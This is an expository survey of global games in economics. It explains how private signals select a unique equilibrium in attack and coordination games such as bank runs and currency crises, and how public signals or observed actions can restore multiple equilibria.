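# Coordination games in which players observe each other's actions

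## Why do coordination games have several equilibria, and how does private information leave only one?

In a coordination game, an action becomes more rewarding as more people take it. The standard example is withdrawing money from a shaky bank. A depositor who expects the others to leave their savings there has little reason to hurry, but one who expects a rush has good reason to join it. Economists have described currency attacks, debt crises, joint investments, riots and revolutions in the same terms. In all of them, everyone taking the action and nobody taking it can both be equilibria, meaning sets of choices that no player wants to change given what the others choose. Game theorists call the existence of more than one equilibrium multiplicity.

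Multiple equilibria are consistent with the fact that real crises often arrive without any obvious bad news, but they leave the timing of crises unexplained. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, observed that the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. A theory with two equilibria cannot explain why the attacks came when they did or predict whether a tax on speculation would have prevented them. Morris and Shin instead assumed that each speculator has slightly different private information about the state of the economy, which often leaves only one equilibrium. But speculators in their model never see each other act, whereas depositors can see a queue and protesters can see a crowd. Whether observing others'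 actions restores the other equilibria depends on why private information removed them.

### The attack game

*Crises and Prices*, by Angeletos and Werning, uses a simple version of the game. A status quo, which may be a bank, a currency peg or a government, has strength θ, called the fundamental. Each of a continuum of players chooses whether to attack, and no single player affects the total. The status quo falls if the share who attack, A, exceeds θ. Attacking has a cost c, between 0 and 1, and a successful attack brings in 1 before that cost.

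| | Status quo falls (A > θ) | Status quo stands |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 − c | −c |
| Do not attack | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is zero for convenience. A depositor who does not withdraw may lose heavily when the bank fails, but depositors' choices depend only on the difference between the payoffs in the two rows.

Suppose first that all players know θ, and know that the others know it. If θ is below 0, the status quo falls even when nobody attacks, so attacking is better whatever the others do. If θ is above 1, the status quo stands even when everybody attacks, so an attacker loses c. If θ is between 0 and 1, everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria. When everyone attacks, A = 1 exceeds θ, so each player earns 1 − c and would earn 0 by dropping out. When nobody attacks, A = 0 is below θ, so a lone attacker would lose c. The payoffs give no reason to expect one outcome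 over the other at θ = 0.4, or even at θ = 0.9, where the status quo is much stronger.

### What changes when each player has a private signal

With private information, the players no longer share knowledge of θ. Player i sees only a private signal, x_i = θ + σ_x ε_i, where the errors ε_i are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). σ_x measures how noisy the signals are. Theorists often use precision instead, which is one divided by the variance, α_x = 1/σ_x².

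Players also need some belief about θ before their signals arrive. The usual choice is a uniform prior over the whole real line, which makes every value of θ equally likely. This isn't a true probability distribution, because the probabilities would add up to infinity, so statisticians call it an improper prior. Morris and Shin (2000), in their survey *Global Games*, explain that an improper prior causes no problems if one uses only the beliefs that players hold after seeing a signal. With this prior, a player who sees x believes that θ is normally distributed with mean x and standard deviation σ_x.

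The uniform prior assumes that players consider values of θ below 0 and above 1 possible, so the possible values include regions where one action is best whatever the other players do. It also assumes that players share no information about θ. If they had started from a bell curve around a value that everyone knew, that value would work just like a public announcement. However, Morris and Shin show that the uniform prior is a good approximation to any smooth prior that gives every value some weight, provided private signals are precise enough.

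Look for an equilibrium in which each player attacks exactly when the private signal is below some cutoff x*. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At a given θ, the share of players with signals below the cutoff is

A(θ) = Φ((x* − θ)/σ_x).

This share shrinks as θ grows, so it equals θ at exactly one point, θ*. Below θ* the attack succeeds and above it the attack fails. That gives one condition, the critical attack size:

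Φ((x* − θ*)/σ_x) = θ*.

The other condition comes from the marginal player, whose signal is exactly x*. This player must be indifferent, which means that the probability of success equals the cost:

Φ((θ* − x*)/σ_x) = c.

The expressions inside the two brackets are the same number with opposite signs, and the normal curve is symmetric, so the two left-hand sides add up to 1. Therefore θ* + c = 1, or

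θ* = 1 − c.

*Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021) uses this result, in which σ_x does not appear, as its benchmark. The noise affects the signal cutoff, x* = 1 − c − σ_x Φ⁻¹(c), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, but not whether the status quo falls at a given θ. If c = 0.3, the status quo falls whenever θ is below 0.7, however noisy the signals are. With σ_x = 0.1, the signal cutoff is about 0.75, so about 94% of players attack and win at θ = 0.6, while about 32% attack and lose their stake at θ = 0.8.

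The size of the noise, σ_x, does not affect θ* because of what the marginal player, who sees x*, believes about everyone else. To that player, (x* − θ)/σ_x is a standard normal variable, and A is Φ of it, so A is uniform between 0 and 1. An attack by 5% of the population is as likely as one by 50% or 95%. The player cannot tell whether their signal is among the lowest or the highest in the population, and a more precise signal does not help, because everyone else's signal is more precise too. The attack succeeds if it is larger than θ*, which has probability 1 − θ*, and setting this equal to c gives the benchmark again. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown events as equally likely. In one of their examples, a game of joint investment, a player could skip the equilibrium reasoning, estimate θ from the signal, treat every share of investors as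 equally likely, and still choose correctly. In the attack game this shortcut is only approximate. With c = 0.3 and σ_x = 0.1, a player using it would attack on any signal below 0.70, whereas the equilibrium cutoff is about 0.75, and the gap closes as the noise vanishes.

With a single threshold, the theory can also predict the effects of a policy. If the cost of attacking rises by 0.1, the range of fundamentals in which the status quo survives widens by 0.1. The theory makes no such prediction when all players know θ.

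### Contagion from the extremes

The derivation assumed that players use a cutoff. A different argument avoids this assumption and also explains why the equilibrium is unique. It starts in the regions where the choice is obvious and works inwards.

With c = 0.3 and σ_x = 0.1 as before, a player with a signal below about 0.05 thinks there is more than a 30% chance that θ is negative, and so attacks no matter what anyone else does. If θ is 0.1, the status quo could survive if nobody attacked, but about 32% of players have signals below 0.05 and will certainly attack, which is more than enough to bring it down. These certain attackers bring down the status quo at every θ up to 0.15. Players can work this out, so those with signals somewhat above 0.05 also find attacking worthwhile, and their attacks bring down the status quo at still higher values of θ. The same reasoning applies from the top,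 starting with players whose signals are so high that they certainly abstain.

| Round of reasoning | Status quo certainly falls below θ = | Status quo certainly stands above θ = |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Limit | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two columns meet at 1 − c, and no other behaviour survives. Game theorists call the procedure iterated elimination of dominated strategies.

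The idea goes back to *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), which defined a global game as one in which the payoffs are drawn at random from a given class of games and each player observes them with some noise. The paper proved that in games with two players and two actions, the elimination argument leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium in which both players take the action that is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action.

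*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), a companion paper, extends the argument to many players. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any one of them can catch hares instead. Each hunter estimates, with some error, how many hares are in the forest. A hunter whose estimate is so high that hares beat a share of the stag leaves regardless of what the others do. A hunter with a slightly lower estimate worries that someone else's is that high, and leaves too. The same reasoning applies to the next lower estimate, and so on down to quite low ones. With ten hunters, cooperation breaks down once the hares are worth more than a tenth of a share of the stag. As in the attack game, this threshold does not depend on the size of the observation errors.

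The hunters lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In their currency paper, Morris and Shin show that even very precise information does not produce it. Suppose each speculator's signal is off by at most 0.01, and one speculator's signal is 0.5 above the point below which the peg is doomed. This speculator knows that the peg is viable and, because two signals can differ by at most 0.02, that the others know it too. Each further level of "everyone knows that everyone knows" uses up another 0.02 of the margin. The 26th level fails because it reaches the region where the peg collapses, even though every speculator knows that the peg is viable.

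It may seem implausible that real speculators reason through 26 levels. The Laplacian shortcut partly answers this objection, since with precise signals it gives almost the same cutoff without them. A more serious objection is that the result depends on the kind of uncertainty. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that it changes if each hunter separately has a small chance of stumbling on a hare, instead of everyone making a noisy estimate of the same hare population. If each of ten hunters has a 1% chance of such an encounter, the other nine all stay at their posts with probability 0.99⁹, about 0.91. A hunter who has met no hare can then rationally stay as long as giving up is worth no more than 0.91 of a share of the stag, so the cooperative equilibrium survives far beyond a tenth of a share. A little doubt therefore doesn't remove multiplicity unless players are unsure about something they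 have in common and their signals about it are correlated.

Morris and Shin applied the method to a continuum of speculators facing a government that defends its currency peg unless the cost is too high. They found a single critical state of the economy below which the government always gives up the peg. But their formula for that state in the limit of small noise was wrong. It implied that the marginal speculator sees even odds of a devaluation, when the odds actually depend on how large an attack the government can withstand. Morris and Shin corrected the formula in their survey and credited Frank Heinemann with finding the error. Yildiz's MIT lecture slides, *Global Games*, derive the corrected formula from the uniform belief about the size of the attack. When the required attack size is θ and the payoff from a successful attack is 1, the formula reduces to θ* = 1 − c, where c is the cost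 of attacking.

Later work extended the result. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, proved uniqueness for a broader class of error distributions, and even when players may condition their choices on sunspots, which are events that don't affect payoffs but could serve as a cue. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that only one outcome remains as noise vanishes in games with any number of players and actions, as long as players want to move in the same direction as the others. That outcome may depend on the detailed structure of the noise, so the independence from σ_x in the attack game is partly due to that game's simplicity.

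### What a public signal of the fundamental does

The argument so far relied on players sharing no information. Suppose they also see a common signal, p = θ + σ_p η, where the error η is the same for everybody. An example is a central bank's published figure for its reserves. The signal is exogenous, meaning that its precision, unlike that of an asset price, does not depend on what the players do.

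Players combine the two signals, weighting each by its precision. The critical attack size has the same form as before, and only the marginal player's estimate of θ changes. Putting the two conditions together, Angeletos and Werning arrive at one equation for the threshold. With k short for σ_x/σ_p², it reads

Φ⁻¹(θ*) − kθ* = √(1 + σ_x²/σ_p²) · Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − kp.

Once the public signal has arrived, the right-hand side is just a number. On the left, Φ⁻¹(θ*) climbs from minus infinity to plus infinity as θ* goes from 0 to 1, and its slope is never less than √(2π), about 2.51, the value it takes at θ* = 1/2. If k is no larger than that, the whole left-hand side keeps rising and hits the number on the right exactly once. If k is larger, the left-hand side dips in the middle, and for some values of p there are three solutions. Hence the equilibrium is unique for every public signal if and only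 if

σ_x ≤ σ_p² √(2π).

Suppose σ_p = 0.3. Then 2.51σ_p² is about 0.23, so there is one equilibrium if the private noise σ_x is below 0.23, and there can be several if it is above. For example, let c = 0.5 and let the public signal be p = 0.5. If σ_x = 0.1, the only threshold is θ* = 0.5. If σ_x = 0.4, there are equilibria with thresholds near 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. The status quo survives for almost every θ between 0 and 1 in the equilibrium with the lowest threshold and falls for almost every such θ in the one with the highest, even though the players and their information are the same in both.

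The marginal player's reasoning explains why the condition compares a standard deviation with a variance. Suppose the public signal is lower than x*. The player concludes that θ is probably a little lower than x*, by roughly the fraction σ_x²/σ_p² of the gap when private signals are precise. To predict the attack, the player compares this shift with the spread of other players' signals, σ_x. Dividing the fraction by σ_x gives σ_x/σ_p². When this ratio is large, the marginal player can be fairly confident that most others have received lower signals and will attack. When it is close to zero, the player again regards all attack sizes as equally likely.

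Sharper private information makes other players' estimates of θ easier to guess, since the estimates all lie close together, but it makes their actions harder to predict near the cutoff. There, a player needs to predict which side of the cutoff the others are on. Only the public signal helps with that, and everyone gives it less weight as their private signals become more precise.

Morris and Shin found the same comparison, with a different constant, in an investment game where the return rises gradually with the number of investors. They also showed that public news can have an outsized effect even when the equilibrium is unique, and that this effect is largest just before multiple equilibria appear. The attack game is similar. With c = 0.5, σ_p = 0.3 and σ_x = 0.2, there is one equilibrium for each public signal, but the threshold is 0.83 if the signal is 0.4 and 0.17 if it is 0.6. If θ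 is 0.5, the status quo falls when the signal is 0.1 too low and survives when it is 0.1 too high, so a unique equilibrium does not guarantee that fundamentals decide the outcome. With σ_x = 0.05, the two thresholds are 0.53 and 0.47, so the same errors move the threshold much less.

As σ_x shrinks towards zero with σ_p fixed, the condition for uniqueness eventually holds, players stop using the public signal, and the threshold approaches 1 − c. At σ_x = 0, θ is common knowledge, and any outcome is possible when θ is between 0 and 1. The set of equilibria changes abruptly at this point because, with even a little noise, a player at the cutoff cannot tell which other players are above it and which are below.

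In *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium*, Hellwig (2000) argued that this limit is not robust, and that multiple equilibria persist near common knowledge as long as there is some valuable public information. The published version, *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig 2002), gives a sharper condition. As the public and private signals both become more precise, all the equilibria of the common-knowledge game return if the public signal's variance, σ_p², goes to zero faster than the private signals' standard deviation, σ_x. Hellwig tied this result to common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge in which everyone thinks a fact likely, thinks it likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. Under the same condition, common p-belief converges to common knowledge.

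When the public and private errors are the same size, the inequality above implies that the equilibrium is unique only if that size is at least 0.40. For any smaller size, several equilibria exist at some public signals. Morris and Shin's uniqueness result near perfect information therefore requires private information to become much more precise than public information.

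## What does seeing others' actions add to knowing about the fundamental?

Depositors can learn about a bank from its accounts and from the queue outside its doors. The queue is an action signal, a noisy observation of what other players do or have done. Grafenhofer and Kuhle point out that it is evidence about both θ and A, the size of the attack. It is evidence about θ because the people in the queue acted on what they knew about the bank. A matters in its own right because a large enough attack brings the bank down.

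Others' actions can be very good evidence about θ. With c = 0.3 and σ_x = 0.1, players who have only private signals attack when their signal is below about 0.75. Anyone who knows this can work out θ from the share of players who attack. Suppose one depositor observes that share with an error of ten percentage points, while everyone else still uses only their own signals. If about half the players are attacking, the depositor can estimate θ to within about 0.025, a quarter of the error in their own signal. But this observation is still a private signal of θ, so if every player had one like it, of people whose choices were already fixed, they would all have more precise private information, which favours a single equilibrium.

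The evidence about A has the opposite effect. A depositor whose signal of θ is exactly at the cutoff considers all attack sizes equally likely, however precise the signal is, and so gives the attack a 30% chance of success. Seeing the crowd is much more informative. If the same depositor sees an attack size of 50%, again with a ten-point error, the chance falls to about 2%. If the depositor sees 90%, it rises to about 97%.

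That calculation assumed the others ignored the crowd, so A depended only on θ. When everyone watches the crowd and responds to it, the same θ can lead to crowds of different sizes. If θ is 0.5, everybody has a reason to stay in a full queue and to keep away if nobody is queuing. Signals of θ look the same in both cases, so players can only tell which case they are in by observing each other. Grafenhofer and Kuhle find that this effect outweighs the evidence about θ when action signals are precise enough.

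### How this differs from herding

In models of herding, people also watch each other, but only for information. Suppose diners arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants. Each diner has a private tip about which is better, tips are right 70% of the time, and diners whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own tip. If the first two diners choose the same restaurant, everyone after them should choose it too, even against a contrary tip, because two tips outweigh one. A long line of diners settles on the worse restaurant about 16% of the time.

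A diner who found out for certain which restaurant was better would stop caring about the crowd, but a depositor who found out that θ was exactly 0.5 would care as much as before about what other depositors did. The fifth diner learns nothing new from the fourth's choice, since the fourth would have followed the others whatever their own tip was. A depositor who withdraws only because others did, however, takes just as much cash out of the bank as one who had read the accounts. Angeletos and Werning describe their model of observed attacks as a bridge between the two literatures, combining the observed actions of herding models with the payoffs of coordination games.

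### Public or private, revisable or final

A signal about others' actions can be public or private. Angeletos and Werning give the example of Argentina in 2001, where bank deposits fell steadily for most of a year before the crisis and the news media reported the decline widely. Each depositor who read the figures knew that others were reading them too. Someone who sees a queue outside a branch has a private signal and must guess what other people have seen. Angeletos and Werning worked out how precise a public signal has to be to bring back multiple equilibria, and Grafenhofer and Kuhle studied the same problem for private signals.

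It also matters whether people can still change their minds. Depositors waiting for a bank to open can go home. Members of a parliament can hold a non-binding test vote before the binding one, and investors can sign letters of intent before the contract. In each case people see a provisional version of the final outcome and can adjust to it. A completed withdrawal, by contrast, stays the same whatever later depositors do. Grafenhofer and Kuhle argue that observing early movers' irreversible choices, or the outcome of a past attack, amounts to receiving another signal of θ.

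| | Still revisable | Already final |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the same record | Published result of a test vote | Published figure for past withdrawals |
| Each player has a separate glimpse | Queue seen in passing | A friend's account of having withdrawn |

Real cases do not always fit one cell. Grafenhofer and Kuhle note that a test vote is a public signal if everyone learns the totals, but is closer to a private one if politicians work out who voted which way by talking in small groups.

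### How can anyone respond to a simultaneous move?

Letting players respond to the size of the attack creates a logical problem, because everyone in the attack game chooses at the same time. The size of the attack depends on their choices, so they are responding to something that does not exist until they have responded. Angeletos and Werning admit that, taken literally, their model "clashes with standard game theory". They intend it as a shorthand for situations in which many people have some information about what others are doing, or can revise their choices when they get it. They also built a version in which a few players move early and the rest watch them, and got similar results.

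Their formal solution is a consistency requirement. Players choose the best action given their private signal and the public record of the attack. Their combined choices make up the attack, which, plus noise, must produce the same record they responded to. Economists use the same idea, called rational expectations, for markets in which traders learn from a price that their own trades determine. Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik (1987), in *The revelation of information in strategic market games*, objected that it does not explain how the information gets into the price, and proposed modelling trade over several periods instead. The same objection applies here, because the requirement identifies which attacks and records are consistent with each other but does not explain how players arrive at them.

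Minelli and Polemarchakis defended the approach in *Information at equilibrium*, a 2001 working paper that a journal published in 2003. They called it "naive" to take simultaneity so literally that players learn nothing from each other's current actions. In one of their examples, a player cannot distinguish two equally likely states. Action T gives a payoff of 2 in the first state and 3 in the second, while action B gives 3 and 1. The player chooses T because its average payoff is higher. But the opponent knows the state and acts differently in each, so in the first state a player who saw the opponent's action would switch to B. The standard definition of equilibrium allows the player to stay with T, whereas Minelli and Polemarchakis require that no player regrets a choice after seeing what the others did.

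When players observe each other's actions exactly, as in Minelli and Polemarchakis's model, any remaining differences in private information don't affect what they do. In the attack game, private information can still matter only if the action signals are noisy. Minelli and Polemarchakis also acknowledge that their definition leaves out the strategic side of revealing information, such as whether a player might act differently to mislead an observer.

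### Equilibrium as a resting point

Another answer is to treat an equilibrium as the place where a process of learning or adjustment stops. Battigalli (2012), in *Comportamento razionale ed equilibrio nei giochi e nelle situazioni sociali*, looks back on his 1987 thesis of that title, which introduced a game-theoretic version of conjectural equilibrium. He later developed the work with Guaitoli. In a conjectural equilibrium, players do what is best given their beliefs about the others, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may still be wrong, as in one of the thesis's examples, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

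| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| R | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

This is a coordination game with two ordinary equilibria, (L, l) and (R, r). Suppose the row player wrongly expects l and chooses L, while the column player wrongly expects R and chooses r. L gives the row player 2 and r gives the column player 1, whatever the opponent does. If players see only their own payoffs, neither discovers the mistake, and (L, r) can continue indefinitely. Seeing each other's actions would end it, so in this example observation removes an outcome instead of adding one.

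*Rationalizable Conjectural Equilibrium* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1994) also requires common knowledge that all players choose optimally given their signals. (L, r) meets this requirement too, because each player's mistaken belief is about an opponent who is behaving sensibly. *Rationalizable conjectural equilibrium* (Esponda, 2013) extends the concept to players who are also uncertain about the environment, and characterises it by a procedure similar to the elimination of dominated strategies in global games.

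Grafenhofer and Kuhle connect their model to this literature, but their players do not hold false beliefs of this kind. The players know how the size of the attack varies with θ in equilibrium, and are unsure only about which θ has occurred. The model shares the idea of a steady state with conjectural equilibrium. People see the queue as it was a moment ago, then join it, leave it or stay where they are, so nobody has to respond to a simultaneous move. In a steady state, their choices keep the queue the same size as the one they saw.

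Suppose each player's glimpse gives z_i = A − θ + σ_z ε_i, a noisy measure of how far the queue's size, A, exceeds the size needed to break the bank, θ. Players stand in the queue whenever z_i is positive, which is reasonable at c = 0.5 for someone with no other reason to expect success or failure. A queue of size A then becomes one of size Φ((A − θ)/σ_z). The table shows this process for θ = 0.45, meaning the bank fails if more than 45% of players are in the queue when it opens.

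| Share of players in the queue | Precise glimpses (σ_z = 0.2), long queue at first | Precise glimpses, short queue at first | Noisy glimpses (σ_z = 0.5), long queue at first | Noisy glimpses, short queue at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| After 1 round | 89% | 23% | 69% | 38% |
| After 2 rounds | 99% | 13% | 69% | 45% |
| After 3 rounds | almost 100% | 6% | 68% | 50% |
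| Steady state | almost 100% | 1% | 67% | 67% |

When people glimpse the queue precisely, its initial size decides whether the same bank survives, but when their glimpses are noisy, so many misjudge the queue that the bank fails whatever the initial size. The example keeps the rule for joining fixed. In a full equilibrium, the rule must also be optimal given how the queue varies with θ. One of Grafenhofer and Kuhle's proofs for separate signals of θ and A uses repeated adjustment to find such equilibria.

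Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, avoids the simultaneity problem without relying on a steady state. Two players each prepare an action, receive a noisy signal of the other's preparation, and then either carry out their plan or revise it. Play ends only when both choose to carry out their plans. By then, each has partial information about what the other will do, although neither has acted.

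### If leaving the queue is free, why does standing in it reveal anything?

Depositors who can freely leave the queue until the bank opens risk nothing by joining it, so they may queue just in case and decide later. If everyone did this regardless of what they knew about the bank, the queue would be equally long outside sound and unsound banks. Depositors could then learn nothing from its length about θ or the eventual attack. They would again have only their private signals of θ, and there would again be a single equilibrium.

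One reply is that people cannot always leave in time. Kamada and Kandori's *revision games* model this. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) describes players who prepare an action and can change it only when a chance to do so arrives at random. Their payoffs depend on the actions they hold at the deadline. If chances arrive at an average rate of λ per minute, the probability that a player gets no chance in the last τ minutes is e^(−λτ). At one chance per minute, this is 37% for the last minute, but only about 1 in 22,000 for the last ten minutes.

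In the attack game, even the smaller risk is a reason not to stand in the wrong place. No single player affects the size of the crowd, so nobody gains by posing as an attacker, and someone who expects the attack to fail does slightly better outside the queue. But even a very small benefit from queuing would outweigh a risk of 1 in 22,000. If a bank pays people in order of arrival, a place near the front is worth much more than avoiding that risk. An early queue may therefore include many people who are only being cautious, and the queue just before opening is better evidence of what people will do.

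The reply also depends on players having no wish to deceive each other. Kuhle's players want to deceive, because one wins exactly when the other loses. He lets them send decoys, such as the inflatable tanks that armies use to mislead enemy scouts. If a scout's signal would otherwise be right three-quarters of the time, decoys that replace a third of the signals are enough to make the signal useless. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) applies the approach to coordination games, where attackers want others to join them and so have less reason to hide their plans. But a large speculator might pretend to attack to start a run, and politicians might use a test vote to frighten a leader they intend to keep.

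The steady-state model does not settle any of this, because it assumes that people choose their place in the queue as if the bank were about to open. That assumption is reasonable for a crowd moments before the doors open, or for investors who forfeit a deposit if they withdraw a letter of intent, but it poorly describes people who joined the queue at dawn to keep their options open.

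## When does a public record of others' actions bring back several equilibria?

A bank regulator might publish a running figure for withdrawals while depositors can still decide what to do. Angeletos and Werning add a figure like this to the attack game. Each player has the usual private signal of θ, with noise σ_x, and everyone also sees the record

y = Φ⁻¹(A) + σ_ε η,

where A is the share of players attacking and η is a standard normal error, the same for everybody. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches shares over the whole number line, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Angeletos and Werning borrowed this form from Amil Dasgupta because it keeps players' beliefs about θ normally distributed. At σ_ε = 1 the record is poor. If half the players attack, an error of one standard deviation makes it look as though 16% or 84% did.

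As before, players' responses to the record, plus the error, must produce the same record.

### How the record becomes a signal of the fundamental

Suppose players attack when their private signal is below a cutoff x*(y), which may depend on the record. The share attacking is then

A = Φ((x*(y) − θ)/σ_x).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and adding the error gives the record:

y = (x*(y) − θ)/σ_x + σ_ε η.

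Multiplying by σ_x and collecting on the left everything that players can observe or work out gives

x*(y) − σ_x y = θ − σ_x σ_ε η.

Anyone who knows the equilibrium and sees y can calculate the left-hand side. The right-hand side is θ plus a normal error with standard deviation σ_xσ_ε. The record therefore gives everyone the same information as a public signal of θ with noise

σ_p = σ_x σ_ε.

More precise private signals also make the public signal more precise. When σ_x is small, almost all players have signals close to θ, so the share attacking changes sharply as θ passes the cutoff. A record of the attack with the same amount of noise then gives a much more precise estimate of θ.

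Angeletos and Werning describe an even simpler case, in which N randomly chosen people announce their private signals to everyone on a talk show. The average announcement is a public signal with noise σ_x/√N. A record with σ_ε = 1 is therefore as informative about θ as one guest's announcement, and a record with σ_ε = 0.5 is as informative as the average of four.

### The threshold for several equilibria

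To find the equilibria, take the marginal player, whose private signal is exactly x*. This player combines x* with the public signal, x* − σ_x y, weighting each by its precision. The resulting estimate of θ is x* − σ_x y/(1 + σ_ε²). Requiring the probability of a successful attack to equal its cost, c, and using the condition that exactly θ* of the players attack when θ = θ*, gives

θ*(y) = Φ( y/(1 + σ_ε²) + σ_ε/√(1 + σ_ε²) · Φ⁻¹(1 − c) ).

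There is one threshold for each record, and it rises with y. A larger reported attack leads players to attack on higher private signals, which makes the attack larger. The number of equilibria depends on how strong this feedback is. If y rises by a small amount, the players' response raises Φ⁻¹(A) by that amount times

(1 + φ/σ_x) / (1 + σ_ε²),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at Φ⁻¹(θ*). If this multiplier never exceeds 1, only one record is consistent with any given θ and η. If it exceeds 1 somewhere, the feedback can sustain several. It exceeds 1 when φ is greater than σ_ε²σ_x, and the greatest possible φ is 1/√(2π), reached at θ* = 1/2. Hence there are several equilibria when

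σ_ε² σ_x < 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Putting σ_p = σ_xσ_ε into the earlier condition for a public signal of θ gives the same inequality.

Let σ_ε = 1, c = 0.5 and θ = 0.52, and suppose the record contains no error. If σ_x = 0.5, about 35% of players attack in the only equilibrium, and the status quo survives. If σ_x = 0.3, an attack by 0.1%, 66% or 99% of players is consistent with the record it produces. The status quo survives only the smallest of these attacks. The 66% attack is fragile because, if players kept adjusting to the latest record, a slightly larger attack would grow to 99% and a slightly smaller one would shrink to 0.1%.

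Better private information has the opposite effect when the precision of the public signal is fixed:

| Private noise | Public signal of θ with fixed noise (σ_p = 0.4) | Public record of the attack (σ_ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| σ_x = 0.5 | Several equilibria | One equilibrium |
| σ_x = 0.3 | One equilibrium | Several equilibria |

In both columns, more precise private signals make other players' actions harder to predict. In the right-hand column, they also make the public signal more precise. Several equilibria exist when σ_x/σ_p² is large enough. With a public record of the attack, this ratio equals 1/(σ_ε²σ_x), which grows as σ_x shrinks.

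A more accurate record has the same effect. With σ_x = 0.3, there are several equilibria if σ_ε is below about 1.15. If a regulator made the published withdrawal figures more accurate, reducing σ_ε from 1.5 to 1, a self-fulfilling run would become possible.

Even when the condition holds, however, some combinations of θ and η allow only one consistent record. Just below the threshold, more than one is rarely possible. With σ_ε = 1, c = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, the chance that the error allows more than one is 13% at σ_x = 0.3, 53% at σ_x = 0.2 and more than 99% at σ_x = 0.1.

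As either kind of noise vanishes, the extreme outcomes of the game with common knowledge return. Angeletos and Werning show that the status quo then survives at almost every θ between 0 and 1 in one equilibrium and falls at almost every such θ in another. They show in their 2004 draft that if the record instead becomes infinitely noisy, players ignore it and the single threshold is again 1 − c.

### What differs between the equilibria

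The formula for θ*(y) gives only one rational response to each public record of the attack, and the equilibria differ in which record appears. With an ordinary public signal, by contrast, players can respond differently to the same signal in two equilibria.

Without noise, each player knows θ and sees A exactly, so they always know their best choice. But for θ between 0 and 1, a full attack and no attack are both equilibria, because each produces a record that makes it the best choice.

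With an ordinary public signal, players could read the same reserve figure and let a sunspot, an irrelevant event, decide whether they attack. With a public record of the attack, the sunspot would have to work through the record, since players who have seen the record have no further choice between equilibria to make. In the data, such a crisis would look like a sensible response to alarming withdrawal figures. The figures would explain each depositor's decision, but θ and the reporting error would not be enough to explain the figures.

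Angeletos and Werning consider only equilibria in which players use cutoffs and the record, after some rescaling, is a linear combination of θ and η, so that beliefs stay normally distributed. Finding several equilibria of this kind is enough to establish multiplicity. But above the threshold, they show only that there is a single equilibrium of this kind. For a public signal with fixed precision, by contrast, if there is only one cutoff equilibrium, there are no other equilibria of any kind.

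The threshold of 0.399 also depends on the form of the record. If the record had an error of ten percentage points whatever the size of the attack, it would be much more informative about θ when half the players attack than when almost all do. Beliefs would no longer be normal, and the threshold would not apply. The mechanism behind the threshold is more general, because it requires only that people's actions reveal more when they are better informed.

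### Prices as an indirect record

In many crises, people watch prices more closely than they watch each other. Atkeson (2001), in a comment on Morris and Shin's *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, used this to question whether global games could describe a market economy. He imagined a crowd facing riot police, with payoffs and private signals like those in the attack game. He then let the crowd see the price of an asset whose payout depends on the insurance claims for the damage. If the price predicts the payout accurately, everyone can infer from it whether the rioters will win, so nobody has any reason to act on their own signal. Atkeson concluded that Morris and Shin's reasoning no longer applies in this case.

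A perfectly accurate price would restore common knowledge and so undo the result. Angeletos and Werning study a noisy price. In their model, players first trade an asset and then decide whether to attack after seeing its price. The parameter γ measures traders' risk aversion. Nobody observes the asset's supply, σ_εη. In the market models, σ_ε measures the noise in supply, which has the same role as the error in the record.

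Suppose that the asset pays θ, perhaps because its return depends on the same economic conditions as the strength of a currency peg. Each trader buys an amount equal to the expected gain per unit divided by γ times the variance of the payout. With normal beliefs this simplifies to

(x_i − p)/(γσ_x²),

where p is the price. Averaging over all traders replaces x_i with θ. Setting total demand equal to supply then gives

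p = θ − γσ_εσ_x² η.

The price is a public signal of θ with noise σ_p = γσ_εσ_x². Halving the private noise halves the noise in a record of the attack, but it cuts the noise in this price to a quarter, because better-informed traders face less risk and take larger positions. Substituting σ_p into the condition for a public signal shows that there are several equilibria when

σ_ε² σ_x³ < 1/(γ²√(2π)).

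With γ = 1 and σ_ε = 1, this holds for σ_x below about 0.74. If traders are twice as risk-averse, the limit falls to about 0.46, because they trade less on what they know and the price reveals less of it. Each combination of θ and η gives only one price, but the same price can lead to different attacks.

### When the attack affects the price

Currency and stock market returns often depend on whether a crisis happens. Angeletos and Werning therefore also consider an asset that pays −Φ⁻¹(A), which is more valuable when fewer people attack. The price then equals this payout minus γσ_εη, so it is the public record of the attack with the sign reversed and with noise γσ_ε in place of σ_ε. Several equilibria exist when

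σ_ε² σ_x < 1/(γ²√(2π)),

and in this model the price itself differs between them. With γ = 1, the earlier example carries over exactly. When σ_x = 0.3, θ = 0.52 and supply is at its average, the three attacks of 99%, 66% and 0.1% correspond to prices of −2.49, −0.42 and 3.04. (Negative prices are possible because the payout can be negative.)

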